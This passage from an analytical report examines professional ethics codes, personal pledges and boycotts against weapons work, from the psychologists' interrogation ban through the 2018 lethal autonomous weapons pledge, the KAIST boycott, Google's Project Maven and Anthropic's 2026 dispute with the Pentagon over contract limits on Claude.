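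The study had only 168 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. The scenarios were also imaginary and didn't involve weapons, and nobody risked a job by giving the ethical answer. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that showing developers the code will change their behavior. Most adults already know they shouldn't lie to customers, and the code adds little to that.

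A code might still help someone who has already decided to refuse an assignment, by giving her an official text to show her manager, but the experiment did not test this. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. Military uses were among the concerns, and some engineers questioned whether their whole industry should exist. Job insecurity and their employers' incentives held them back more often than difficulty in recognising a problem. That suggests professional societies would achieve more by helping members who refuse an assignment, as IEEE did in 1975, than by improving the wording of their codes.

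### Stricter codes and personal oaths

Small groups of scientists have written codes that are much more critical of weapons. At Uppsala University in Sweden, a few researchers from several fields worked on one from 1981 to 1984. They doubted that scientists could ethically support weapons development at all, given how destructive modern war had become. But their code, reprinted in *The ethics of science and scholarship* (Fawcett 1994), still asks individual scientists to judge their own research and to stop if they consider it unethical. Because the researchers did not represent a membership organization, they could be frank without having to satisfy thousands of colleagues in the arms industry, but they also had no members to discipline.

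*A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers* (Paldy, 1998) proposed a narrower rule that more people might accept. Scientists would refuse only work that violated an arms control treaty their own country had signed. An international clearing house would receive reports of violations, protect informants' identities and help those in danger find asylum. The scheme would have supported people like Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. It would not have affected the drone engineer. Nor would it have affected the Indian and Pakistani scientists who prepared the 1998 nuclear tests, because neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paldy also acknowledged that Iraqi scientists had described threats of prison and torture, which a code can do little about.

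Other campaigners have asked students and scientists to make a personal promise. *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers* collects several:

- Student Pugwash USA, a student group inspired by the conferences that Joseph Rotblat helped found, asks people not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings".
- Four American groups drew up a pledge never to take part in designing, making or using nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or the means of delivering them. It also covers research that signatories have reason to believe others will use for that purpose.
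- The Graduation Pledge asks students to "explore and take into account" the social and environmental consequences of any job they consider, and to try to improve their employers' conduct in both respects.

The second pledge is the easiest to check because it names the weapons. A signatory who designs a nuclear missile has plainly broken it, whereas a signatory of the Student Pugwash pledge could design the same missile and claim to have kept the pledge because the missile is meant to prevent a war.

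No known study has followed the signatories of these pledges into their careers. Some have probably turned down weapons jobs, but students who signed a promise to work for peace were unlikely to look for such jobs anyway. To measure the pledges' effect, researchers would need to compare signatories with classmates who held similar views but did not sign.

Laboratory experiments give some reason to think that an oath can change behavior. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues paid people in a way that rewarded lying and asked some of them to first sign an oath to tell the truth. The oath reduced lying, and the effect was largest when the instructions explicitly called false statements lies, in which case such statements fell by half. The participants made their decisions within minutes of signing, whereas an engineer who takes a pledge at graduation may receive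 a doubtful assignment ten years later. Still, people seem to keep a promise better when they cannot pretend that they aren't breaking it, which supports the more specific pledges.

In 1970 Charles Schwartz, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, required students in one of his classes to take an oath affirming that science should enhance life and not cause harm to man. The chancellor formally reprimanded him. Schwartz had used his authority as a teacher to obtain a moral pledge, and students who took the oath to stay in the class had made only a weak commitment.

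### The psychologists' ban on interrogation work

American psychologists adopted a much more forceful rule in 2015, on the interrogation of prisoners. Interrogation is not weapons work, but the rule shows what a professional society can do when its members need licences and their employer takes the society's rules seriously.

After the September 2001 attacks, psychologists advised interrogators at the American military prison at Guantánamo Bay. Two other psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, designed the brutal methods, including waterboarding, that the CIA used in its secret prisons. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that psychologists could ethically help with interrogations and keep them safe and legal. Most of its voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

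In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association took the opposite course and told its members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would try to use only psychologists as advisers. The work shifted easily from one profession to the other because the psychologists' rules still allowed it.

Many psychologists were unhappy with those rules. In 2008, 59% of the association's members voting in a referendum chose to keep psychologists out of prisons that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or an independent group. The association's leaders did little to enforce the result. They later hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former prosecutor, to investigate accusations that the association had helped the government justify torture. His report, published in July 2015, found that association officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to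 keep the ethics rules loose, largely to win the Pentagon's favour. Several of the people he criticised rejected his findings and sued for defamation.

On 7 August 2015 the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national-security interrogations. By the end of the year the general responsible for Guantánamo had cited the new policy in ordering psychologists withdrawn from a wide range of work with detainees. In January 2016 a senior Pentagon official asked the association to reconsider, but it kept the ban. In 2018 its council voted 105 to 57 against letting military psychologists treat detainees at sites like Guantánamo. The ban therefore also removed psychologists who could have provided mental health care, though psychiatrists and nurses still could.

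The association's ban worked partly because it named an activity and a kind of place. A psychologist at Guantánamo could not justify the work by her own judgement, as an engineer can under the ACM code. Military psychologists also need a state licence, and many state boards use the association's ethics code or a similar one. A psychologist who ignored the ban could lose the licence she needed for both military work and any later civilian job. The Pentagon also had few substitutes, because the psychiatrists had already withdrawn.

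Even so, the Pentagon gave up little. President Obama had banned the harshest methods in January 2009, and by 2015 Guantánamo held little more than 100 prisoners, most of whom had been there for over a decade and had little new to tell interrogators. If the association had adopted the same rule in 2005, the military would have had to choose between losing its advisers and openly rejecting the profession's ethics. The association also had no power over the CIA's two psychologists, because Jessen was not a member and Mitchell had resigned in 2006. A Texas licensing board had dismissed a complaint against Mitchell in 2011, so the threat to a psychologist's licence was weaker in practice than the formal rules implied.

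An engineering society that copied the ban would have less power over its members. A missile company can hire engineers who belong to no society and have no licence, and many members who work in defence would probably leave the society rather than give up their jobs.

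## The researchers' pledges on lethal autonomous weapons and the KAIST boycott

AI researchers don't need a licence, and no professional society has barred them from weapons work as the psychologists' association barred its members from interrogations. Researchers who opposed lethal autonomous weapons instead asked governments for a ban in 2015. In 2018 they pledged not to work on such weapons, and 56 of them threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university. Many of the same people took part each time, but only the pledge restricted their own work.

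### The 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, released its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This would include an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles, nor remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions.

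The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter does not define "offensive" or "meaningful", though the scope of the ban depends on both. For example, a sentry gun on a border defends a country but can also kill a refugee who walks towards it, so it is unclear whether the gun would count as offensive.

The letter's signatories promised nothing about their own work. An engineer could sign it and keep designing targeting software without necessarily being a hypocrite, because she might want a law that also bound her employer's competitors.

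The letter argued mainly that these weapons need no rare materials, so if one major power developed them, others would follow, and the weapons would become cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators. It also appealed to the field's interests, warning of a public backlash against AI. It claimed that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. That may be true, but states that wanted such weapons still found enough scientists to develop them.

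About 1,500 people had signed when the letter came out, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. By 15 January 2016, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty, counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people among the signatories. The total had reached 34,378 by May 2026.

### The 2018 pledge

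Three years after the letter, the Future of Life Institute asked people to limit their own conduct. Signatories of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others who do. They present this as a standard for themselves while there are no international laws on these weapons.

More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge on lethal autonomous weapons when it was announced on 18 July 2018 (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). The organisations included Google DeepMind and University College London. The individuals included DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures.

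The 2,400 signatories are only about 15% of the letter's total, but this doesn't prove that researchers avoided the stricter promise, because most of the letter's signatories were not AI researchers. The numbers among researchers alone may have been much closer, although some of the 2,400 also came from outside the field, including a British member of parliament.

The pledge describes the weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Conn's announcement defines them more specifically as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person when nobody makes the final decision. It excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons.

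The pledge provides no monitoring, complaints procedure or penalty. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures on its 2015 letter, for example by email, but the list of names in its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) covers only how the institute confirms that a person signed. The pledge does not specify whether an organisation's signature binds its staff. A university that wanted to turn the promise into a rule on contracts would have to write that rule itself.

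The most serious omission in the 2018 pledge is that it does not say which components a signatory may build. The Star Wars pledge named a single programme, but a lethal autonomous weapon combines parts that also go into ordinary drones, delivery robots and cars. University College London, for example, signed the 2018 pledge, and *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020) lists it among British universities that worked with the defence ministry or arms companies, in its case on imaging and sensors. The pledge does not clearly forbid such work.

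### What a signatory could do on a drone project

Suppose an army orders a small drone that searches an area for enemy soldiers and needs an operator's approval for each attack. The army may later let the drone attack without approval.

| Part of the project | Could a signatory work on it? |
|---|---|
| Take-off, landing and navigation | Probably, while an operator chooses the targets |
| Recognising soldiers in video | Probably, but the same software could later choose targets alone |
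| The screen where the operator approves attacks | Yes, if the operator has a real choice |
| Shooting down incoming drones | Yes, if the system attacks only weapons |
| Software that chooses a person and fires | No |

Beck and colleagues, writing for the Dutch peace group PAX, consider autonomous take-off, navigation and refuelling less controversial than autonomous targeting. This distinction is sensible for a general-purpose drone. But if a signatory knows the army intends to remove the operator, even her navigation software supports the development of a weapon she pledged not to support.

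The pledge is harder to apply if she doesn't know about the army's change. The 1987 pledge against military biology covered only work that signatories did "knowingly", but the 2018 pledge has no such condition. Read strictly, the 2018 pledge would make her responsible even though the army made the change years after she left. Few people would sign on those terms, so most signatories probably understand it to cover only what they know or should expect.

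The operator's approval can also become a formality. If one person supervises 20 drones and each finds a possible target every minute, the operator has three seconds for each decision. A human still approves every attack, so the drones might be acceptable under Conn's definition, but three seconds is too short to check whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel.

The pledge most clearly forbids removing the software's request for approval, which may be the step that needs the least skill. Recognising soldiers reliably in poor light is hard, but once the software can do that, a competent programmer could remove the request fairly quickly. If signatories refuse only this last step, the army can find somebody else to do it. The pledge would restrict a programme much more if signatories also refused to build target recognition, but it does not require this.

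### KAIST and Hanwha

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's leading research universities, opened a centre for defence AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018), published in The Korea Times, reported that the two were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part. The centre had four priorities: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, a system for training pilots, and software for tracking objects. Hanwha hoped to finish all four by the end of the year.

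Jun also described weapons that would find and destroy targets without human control and mentioned armed quadcopters. These were examples of autonomous weapons in general, but the boycott's organisers and some later reports treated them as the centre's own projects. The organisers still had reason to ask questions, because object tracking can help aim a gun and the centre's stated purpose was military.

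On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked South Korea to explain what the centre was for. Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. Russell later said that, as far as he knew, neither the campaign nor Walsh received a reply. After two weeks Walsh asked colleagues to join a boycott.

The researchers announced the boycott on 4 April 2018, five days before United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until Shin assured them that its research centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The signatories, none of whom worked in South Korea, came from 30 countries and included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known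 researchers in AI.

KAIST replied within hours, according to NDTV. Shin said the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would do no research that violated human dignity, including on the weapons the letter had described. He used the researchers' phrase about meaningful human control. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that KAIST also said it would keep working with Hanwha. The university removed the news of the centre's opening from its website and began to call Hanwha Systems an "IT firm".

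Walsh at first thought Shin's letter left some questions unanswered. But the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April, according to an update in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018).

The threat worked quickly because a boycott would have seriously harmed KAIST and the researchers asked for little. They threatened to boycott the whole university, so a centre with 25 researchers put everyone's foreign contacts at risk. To end the dispute, Shin only had to promise not to do something that he said KAIST had never planned. He did not have to break a contract or cancel a project.

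### What KAIST did afterwards

The centre's work did not visibly change. During the boycott, KAIST listed the same four tasks that Jun had reported in February. The list, as reported by NDTV, included tracking and recognising objects, the task closest to aiming a weapon. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, Shin mentioned logistics, navigation and pilot training but not object tracking.

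Russell knew the result was limited. In *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Hsu quotes him as calling it "the best we could hope for" short of KAIST giving up the contract. Russell added that many signatories wanted to watch what the university did next, but the agreement gave them no right to inspect anything. Hsu's headline is wrong, because no project is known to have ended. Beck and colleagues also overstate the result when they present KAIST as an example of scientists preventing lethal autonomous weapons. The centre's tasks were the same before and after the boycott, so there is little evidence that it had planned one.

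The researchers did get a public promise that they could later hold KAIST to. They also got a forum on AI ethics, which KAIST hosted on 21 June 2018. UnBias (2018) lists Walsh among the speakers. The Korea Times (2018) reported that one of the groups behind the event had studied AI ethics since 2016, so KAIST had some interest in the subject before the boycott.

There seems to be little public record of what the 2018 centre produced, but KAIST took on more defence work:

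- In 2019 it won a seven-year project to run a Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center. KAIST announced at the same time a six-year defence laboratory for groups of unmanned systems, with 3.6 billion won.
- In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement on research and training with KAIST's graduate school of AI, according to Lee, in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*.
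- In July 2023 another Hanwha company, Hanwha Aerospace, opened an "Autonomy Hub" at KAIST to develop self-driving military vehicles, as reported by Kim (2023), in *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs*. Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* describes vehicles that would find their own way over rough ground.

None of this necessarily broke Shin's promise, which allowed military research as long as humans kept meaningful control of weapons. There is no sign that the researchers renewed their boycott.

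Hanwha's own weapons also became more autonomous. Before the boycott, the company had a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, and was developing an unmanned vehicle to support infantry. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a PAX survey of 50 arms producers, listed both but recorded no Hanwha policy on human control. In 2021 the army began trials of a newer Hanwha vehicle that could detect gunfire and "autonomously" aim and attack, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Defense Begins Military Trial Operation of Intelligent Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle*.

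A later vehicle, the Arion-SMET, can drive itself across unknown ground and automatically track and aim at targets. According to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aerospace Signs Contract for Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Performance Testing*, its gun has a remote-control firing system, which suggests that a human decides when to shoot. South Korea chose the Arion-SMET for its armed forces in July 2026 (*South Korea Selects Hanwha Aerospace for Military AI Unmanned Ground Vehicle Project*, 2026). Hanwha has also promoted a loitering munition, which circles an area and then uses AI to identify and destroy a target (*S. Korea Shows Off Unmanned AI Weaponry*). The description doesn't specify whether an operator must approve the attack.

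The boycott therefore changed what KAIST said in public but had no visible effect on Hanwha. The researchers had not asked Hanwha for anything, and they had little leverage over it because it could use its own engineers and work with other universities. By January 2025 it had research agreements with ten institutions, including KAIST, according to Asia Economy's *Launch of 'Hanwha Aerospace Hub'*.

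### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Some researchers thought a ban would lead to more deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had done research for the US Army, argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or desire for revenge, he reasoned, and it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, because losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier. Arkin designed software that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and block any that would break them.

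Arkin supported his argument with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them. He favoured a moratorium on the use of autonomous weapons until they could meet legal standards, and he objected to a permanent ban because it might prevent anyone from finding out whether they could.

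Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who taught at Stanford, made a similar point about landmines in 2015. He argued that an ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, so a mine that could recognise and spare a child would be an improvement.

Russell, Walsh and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that year that this reasoning assumes armies would fight the same battles with robots as they do with soldiers. They argued that if governments risk fewer of their own people, they may attack more often, and more civilians could die even if each attack is more careful. Dictators could also leave out Arkin's software. Bengio also objected on moral grounds, saying that machines don't understand moral values, so a human should take a significant part in any decision about someone's life.

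Arkin's comparison is strongest for a narrow use, such as a ship's gun firing at an approaching boat far from civilians. It is weakest in a city, where a robot must tell a fighter from a frightened resident and recognise someone trying to surrender. The two sides also disagree about how often governments would go to war if they had these weapons, which laboratory tests cannot settle.

### Does refusal leave the work to others?

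The most common practical objection to signing is that somebody else, such as a rival country or a less scrupulous colleague, will build the weapons. The 2015 letter made this objection harder to answer by stressing how cheap and simple the weapons would be, since cheap weapons are difficult to ban.

Supporters reply that a ban can work without being perfect. In an essay supporting the letter, The Conversation (2015) pointed out that armed forces could still use any defensive technology they liked. A country that gave up robots that hunt people could therefore keep systems that shoot such robots down. These systems help against a small group with a few illegal drones, but they are less reassuring against a major power with thousands, because defences may fail and the threat of retaliation may matter more.

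The argument about rivals persuades many people. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which Americans opposed developing AI weapons for war by 48% to 39%. Their opinions changed when they were asked to suppose that another country was working on such weapons.

The argument that refusing weapons work weakens one's own country works better against a one-sided ban than against an individual's refusal. One researcher who declines a job does not disarm her country, and a pledge with signatories in 90 countries does not obviously favour any of them. For the same reason, her refusal alone probably will not stop the weapon from being developed.

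Russell gave a reason to refuse weapons work even if refusing does not stop the weapon. He compared AI researchers with doctors, who have a strict policy against taking part in executions. A doctor who refuses may not save the prisoner, but she keeps her profession out of the killing. Walsh set a similar limit. He told Times Higher Education (*Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018) that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot", but that machines should not decide who lives or dies.

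In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) go further than the pledges and urge AI researchers to avoid military money even for basic research. They cite David Gray Widder and colleagues, who studied American defence grant announcements from 2007 to 2023. Some announcements for basic research stated the aim of building lasting relationships between universities and the Pentagon, or of training students for defence work. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that refusal is harder for some people than for others. A tenured professor can usually find another grant, while a foreign student who joins a protest may face extra risks.

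### What AI researchers say they would do

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers share the signatories' objection to lethal autonomous weapons but do not object to military work in general. In a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, nearly three in five strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Only about one in twenty strongly opposed their working on military logistics software.

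People in industry were also open to military work. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed staff with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020, two years after thousands of Google employees had protested against a Pentagon contract. Of those who answered a general question about Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

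Willingness to take part depended heavily on the kind of project. Each respondent read about one of five hypothetical contracts and said whether they would work on it. Of those given a contract to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% for a contract to make American soldiers more effective with augmented-reality headsets. A majority of all respondents also said they would be more willing if the money was only for basic research, the distinction that Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia reject.

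These figures are rough. Aiken and colleagues wrote to about 4,000 people, and 160 (4%) replied. Only 19 people considered the American headset contract, so the 42% is eight people. People with strong views for or against the Pentagon may also have been more likely to reply. And a headset is not a lethal autonomous weapon, so the survey does not show how many people would build such a weapon.

Foreign threats could widen the gap between the two camps, since a crisis would probably bring in more of the people who were already willing and persuade few of the objectors. Among people who already felt positive about Pentagon work, 40% said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative.

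Even very wide opposition might leave enough willing people to build a weapon, unless the objectors included nearly everyone with some essential skill. AI skills are hard to monopolise because researchers publish many of their methods and much of their code.

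## What was built after the autonomous-weapons pledges

After 2018, armies bought large numbers of drones that can steer themselves into a target, and a few that may also be able to choose the target. None of these drone programmes is known to have stalled because researchers signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Some signatories, including Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, moved closer to military work. Researchers had asked governments for a ban in 2015, and at the end of 2026 governments were still discussing whether to negotiate one.

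### Which weapons choose their own targets

Weapons that attack without a human decision existed before the pledge. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. It targets equipment rather than people, although the radar's crew may die.

The evidence about newer weapons varies a great deal:

| Weapon | User | What it reportedly does | Evidence of attacks without a human decision |
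|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter | Forces allied with Libya's government, 2020 | Attacks with no data link to an operator | A UN panel described the capability but documented no death from it. The maker says an operator must approve each attack |
| Saker Scout | Ukraine | Recognises 64 types of military equipment | In 2023 the maker told *New Scientist* that the drone had attacked on its own on a small scale |
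| V2U | Russia | Searches for and selects targets | Ukrainian military intelligence described it in 2025 |
| Auterion strike kits | Ukraine | Keep a drone on a target as it closes in | None, because an operator picks the target |

The last kind is by far the most common. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator in the final seconds of flight, so both sides in Ukraine have added software that can finish the attack without the operator. The operator marks a tank on the screen and the software follows it. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy 33,000 of Auterion's kits for Ukraine. A human still chooses each target, so an engineer who had signed the pledge could probably work on the kits without breaking it.

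The same camera and processor could also search for a tank that nobody had marked. Outsiders would struggle to tell when this happened, because a video of the strike looks the same whether an operator or the software chose the target. They therefore rely on accounts from people with a stake in the answer. Saker wanted to sell drones, and Ukrainian intelligence had reason to make a Russian weapon sound alarming.

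In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in conflict zones in a few instances. The report adds that they have not been widely deployed. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pledge, went further the same day, saying in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that such weapons "are killing innocent civilians". He may be right, but the more cautious account fits the evidence better, since no public investigation has shown that a particular civilian died because software chose the target.

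Human approval can also be cursory. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that the system decided whom to attack. The pledge does not clearly cover Lavender, because the system is not a weapon and, by both accounts, a human approved each strike.

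A Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, says that commanders must be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but it does not require a human to approve every attack. Later that year the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats by August 2025. The Pentagon reportedly had only hundreds by then, because some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or slow to make. There is no sign that a shortage of willing researchers contributed to the shortfall.

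### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video, which had piled up faster than analysts could watch it. Google's share of the work was worth at least $9 million. After the contract became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

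The protest almost certainly caused the withdrawal. Leaked emails showed that Google's managers had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year, which gave them a strong reason to continue. The researchers' pledge played no part, since it came nearly seven weeks after the withdrawal. It would also have allowed Maven, because the software labelled objects for human analysts.

After Google left, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of Maven, and Microsoft, Amazon and the weapons company Anduril also won contracts. In May 2024 Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps officers choose targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's original contract covered only a small part of what Maven became, so these sums don't measure what the company gave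 up. But the Pentagon could get the work done without Google, as it had after Stanford and MIT gave up laboratories in the 1970s.

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, promising not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. This promise went further than the pledge because it also covered weapons under full human control. Google could still work with the armed forces on subjects such as cybersecurity and training, and nobody outside the company could stop it from changing the principles.

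On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of uses it had ruled out, including weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague announced the change in a post, where they argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help to support national security. Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Dropping a promise about all weapons did not break that pledge, because the company could still refuse to build autonomous ones. But signatories were also supposed to set a standard while there was no law, and Hassabis helped remove the stricter standard his company had set.

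Google's staff had less influence in 2024 than in 2018. In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of that division, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. The Maven letter had also attracted about 5% of employees, but across Google. The company gave up the Maven contract in 2018 but kept its military contracts in 2024, and that April it had dismissed about 50 people after protests over a cloud-computing deal with Israel. Google had more to lose by refusing military work in 2024 because Microsoft and Amazon had become established suppliers. Technology workers also found it harder to change jobs than in 2018.

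### Musk's companies and the academic signatories

Elon Musk signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that his companies SpaceX and xAI, which had just merged, were competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize to develop drone swarms that follow spoken orders. Later stages of the contest would reportedly cover finding targets and running a whole mission.

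Whether this breaks the pledge depends on whether a human or the swarm chooses the targets. If an officer orders the drones to destroy a particular truck, a human has chosen the target. If the officer orders them to clear a hill and the drones decide whom to attack, Musk's companies would be building what he promised not to support. It is unclear from the reports which it would be. Either way, entering the contest is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the pledge, since a system that can turn a vague order into an attack by many drones removes most of the practical obstacles to an autonomous attack.

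There is much less evidence about what academic signatories did after the pledge. None is publicly known to have turned down a contract because of it, or to have worked on a lethal autonomous weapon after signing it, but either could have happened without becoming public.

Even when a researcher refuses military money, it would be hard to credit the pledge. Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, has publicly explained why he takes none, but he made that decision decades before the 2018 pledge, after learning that the Pentagon was interested in his work on mental maps because it might help guide cruise missiles.

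An academic's signature also has no effect on the rest of the university. In 2019 MIT, where Tegmark is a professor, agreed to run an AI research programme with the US Air Force, which planned to spend about $15 million a year on it. The agreement did not break Tegmark's promise, and the Air Force did not need his help.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Unlike a pledge, a limit in a contract binds the customer. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep two such limits in its agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

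Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms from a later court opinion. Anthropic had relaxed many of its usual rules for national security customers, but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. That wording was incompatible with Anthropic's terms because no American law bans autonomous weapons.

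The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

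Anthropic's position was narrower than the pledge. When he refused, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such weapons more reliable. A signatory of the 2018 pledge could not have made that offer, because the pledge rules out taking part in development.

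The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, but it objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out. That is a reasonable concern, since an army cannot stop mid-battle to ask a company what its contract allows. But officials could have addressed it by buying from someone else. Declaring the company a security risk also kept defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and it showed other suppliers what might happen if they refused.

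The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk covered by the law. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain despite its win in San Francisco. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company was weighing its options after the ruling.

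### What rival suppliers agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Anthropic's deadline. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the wording it published lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and bars them from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, which does not currently require a person to approve each attack, so this limit adds little to the rules the Pentagon already follows.

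On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on its classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists Google among them. Google's agreement reportedly says that its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no veto over lawful operations.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to prevent this. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge and backed Anthropic in a court filing. Turner also messaged the chief executive and proposed a framework for military work, which nobody evaluated. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but then it signed. Turner had also hoped to rally well-known researchers at a conference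 of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where he spoke to Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pledge. He afterwards accused the association of staying silent on the ethics of AI.

In June a Google director also resigned over the Pentagon contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable" (Collins, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, left in October (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She objected to Google's existing military contracts, not to a possible future catastrophe. The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). These resignations changed the conduct of those who left, but there is no sign that Google has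 reconsidered.

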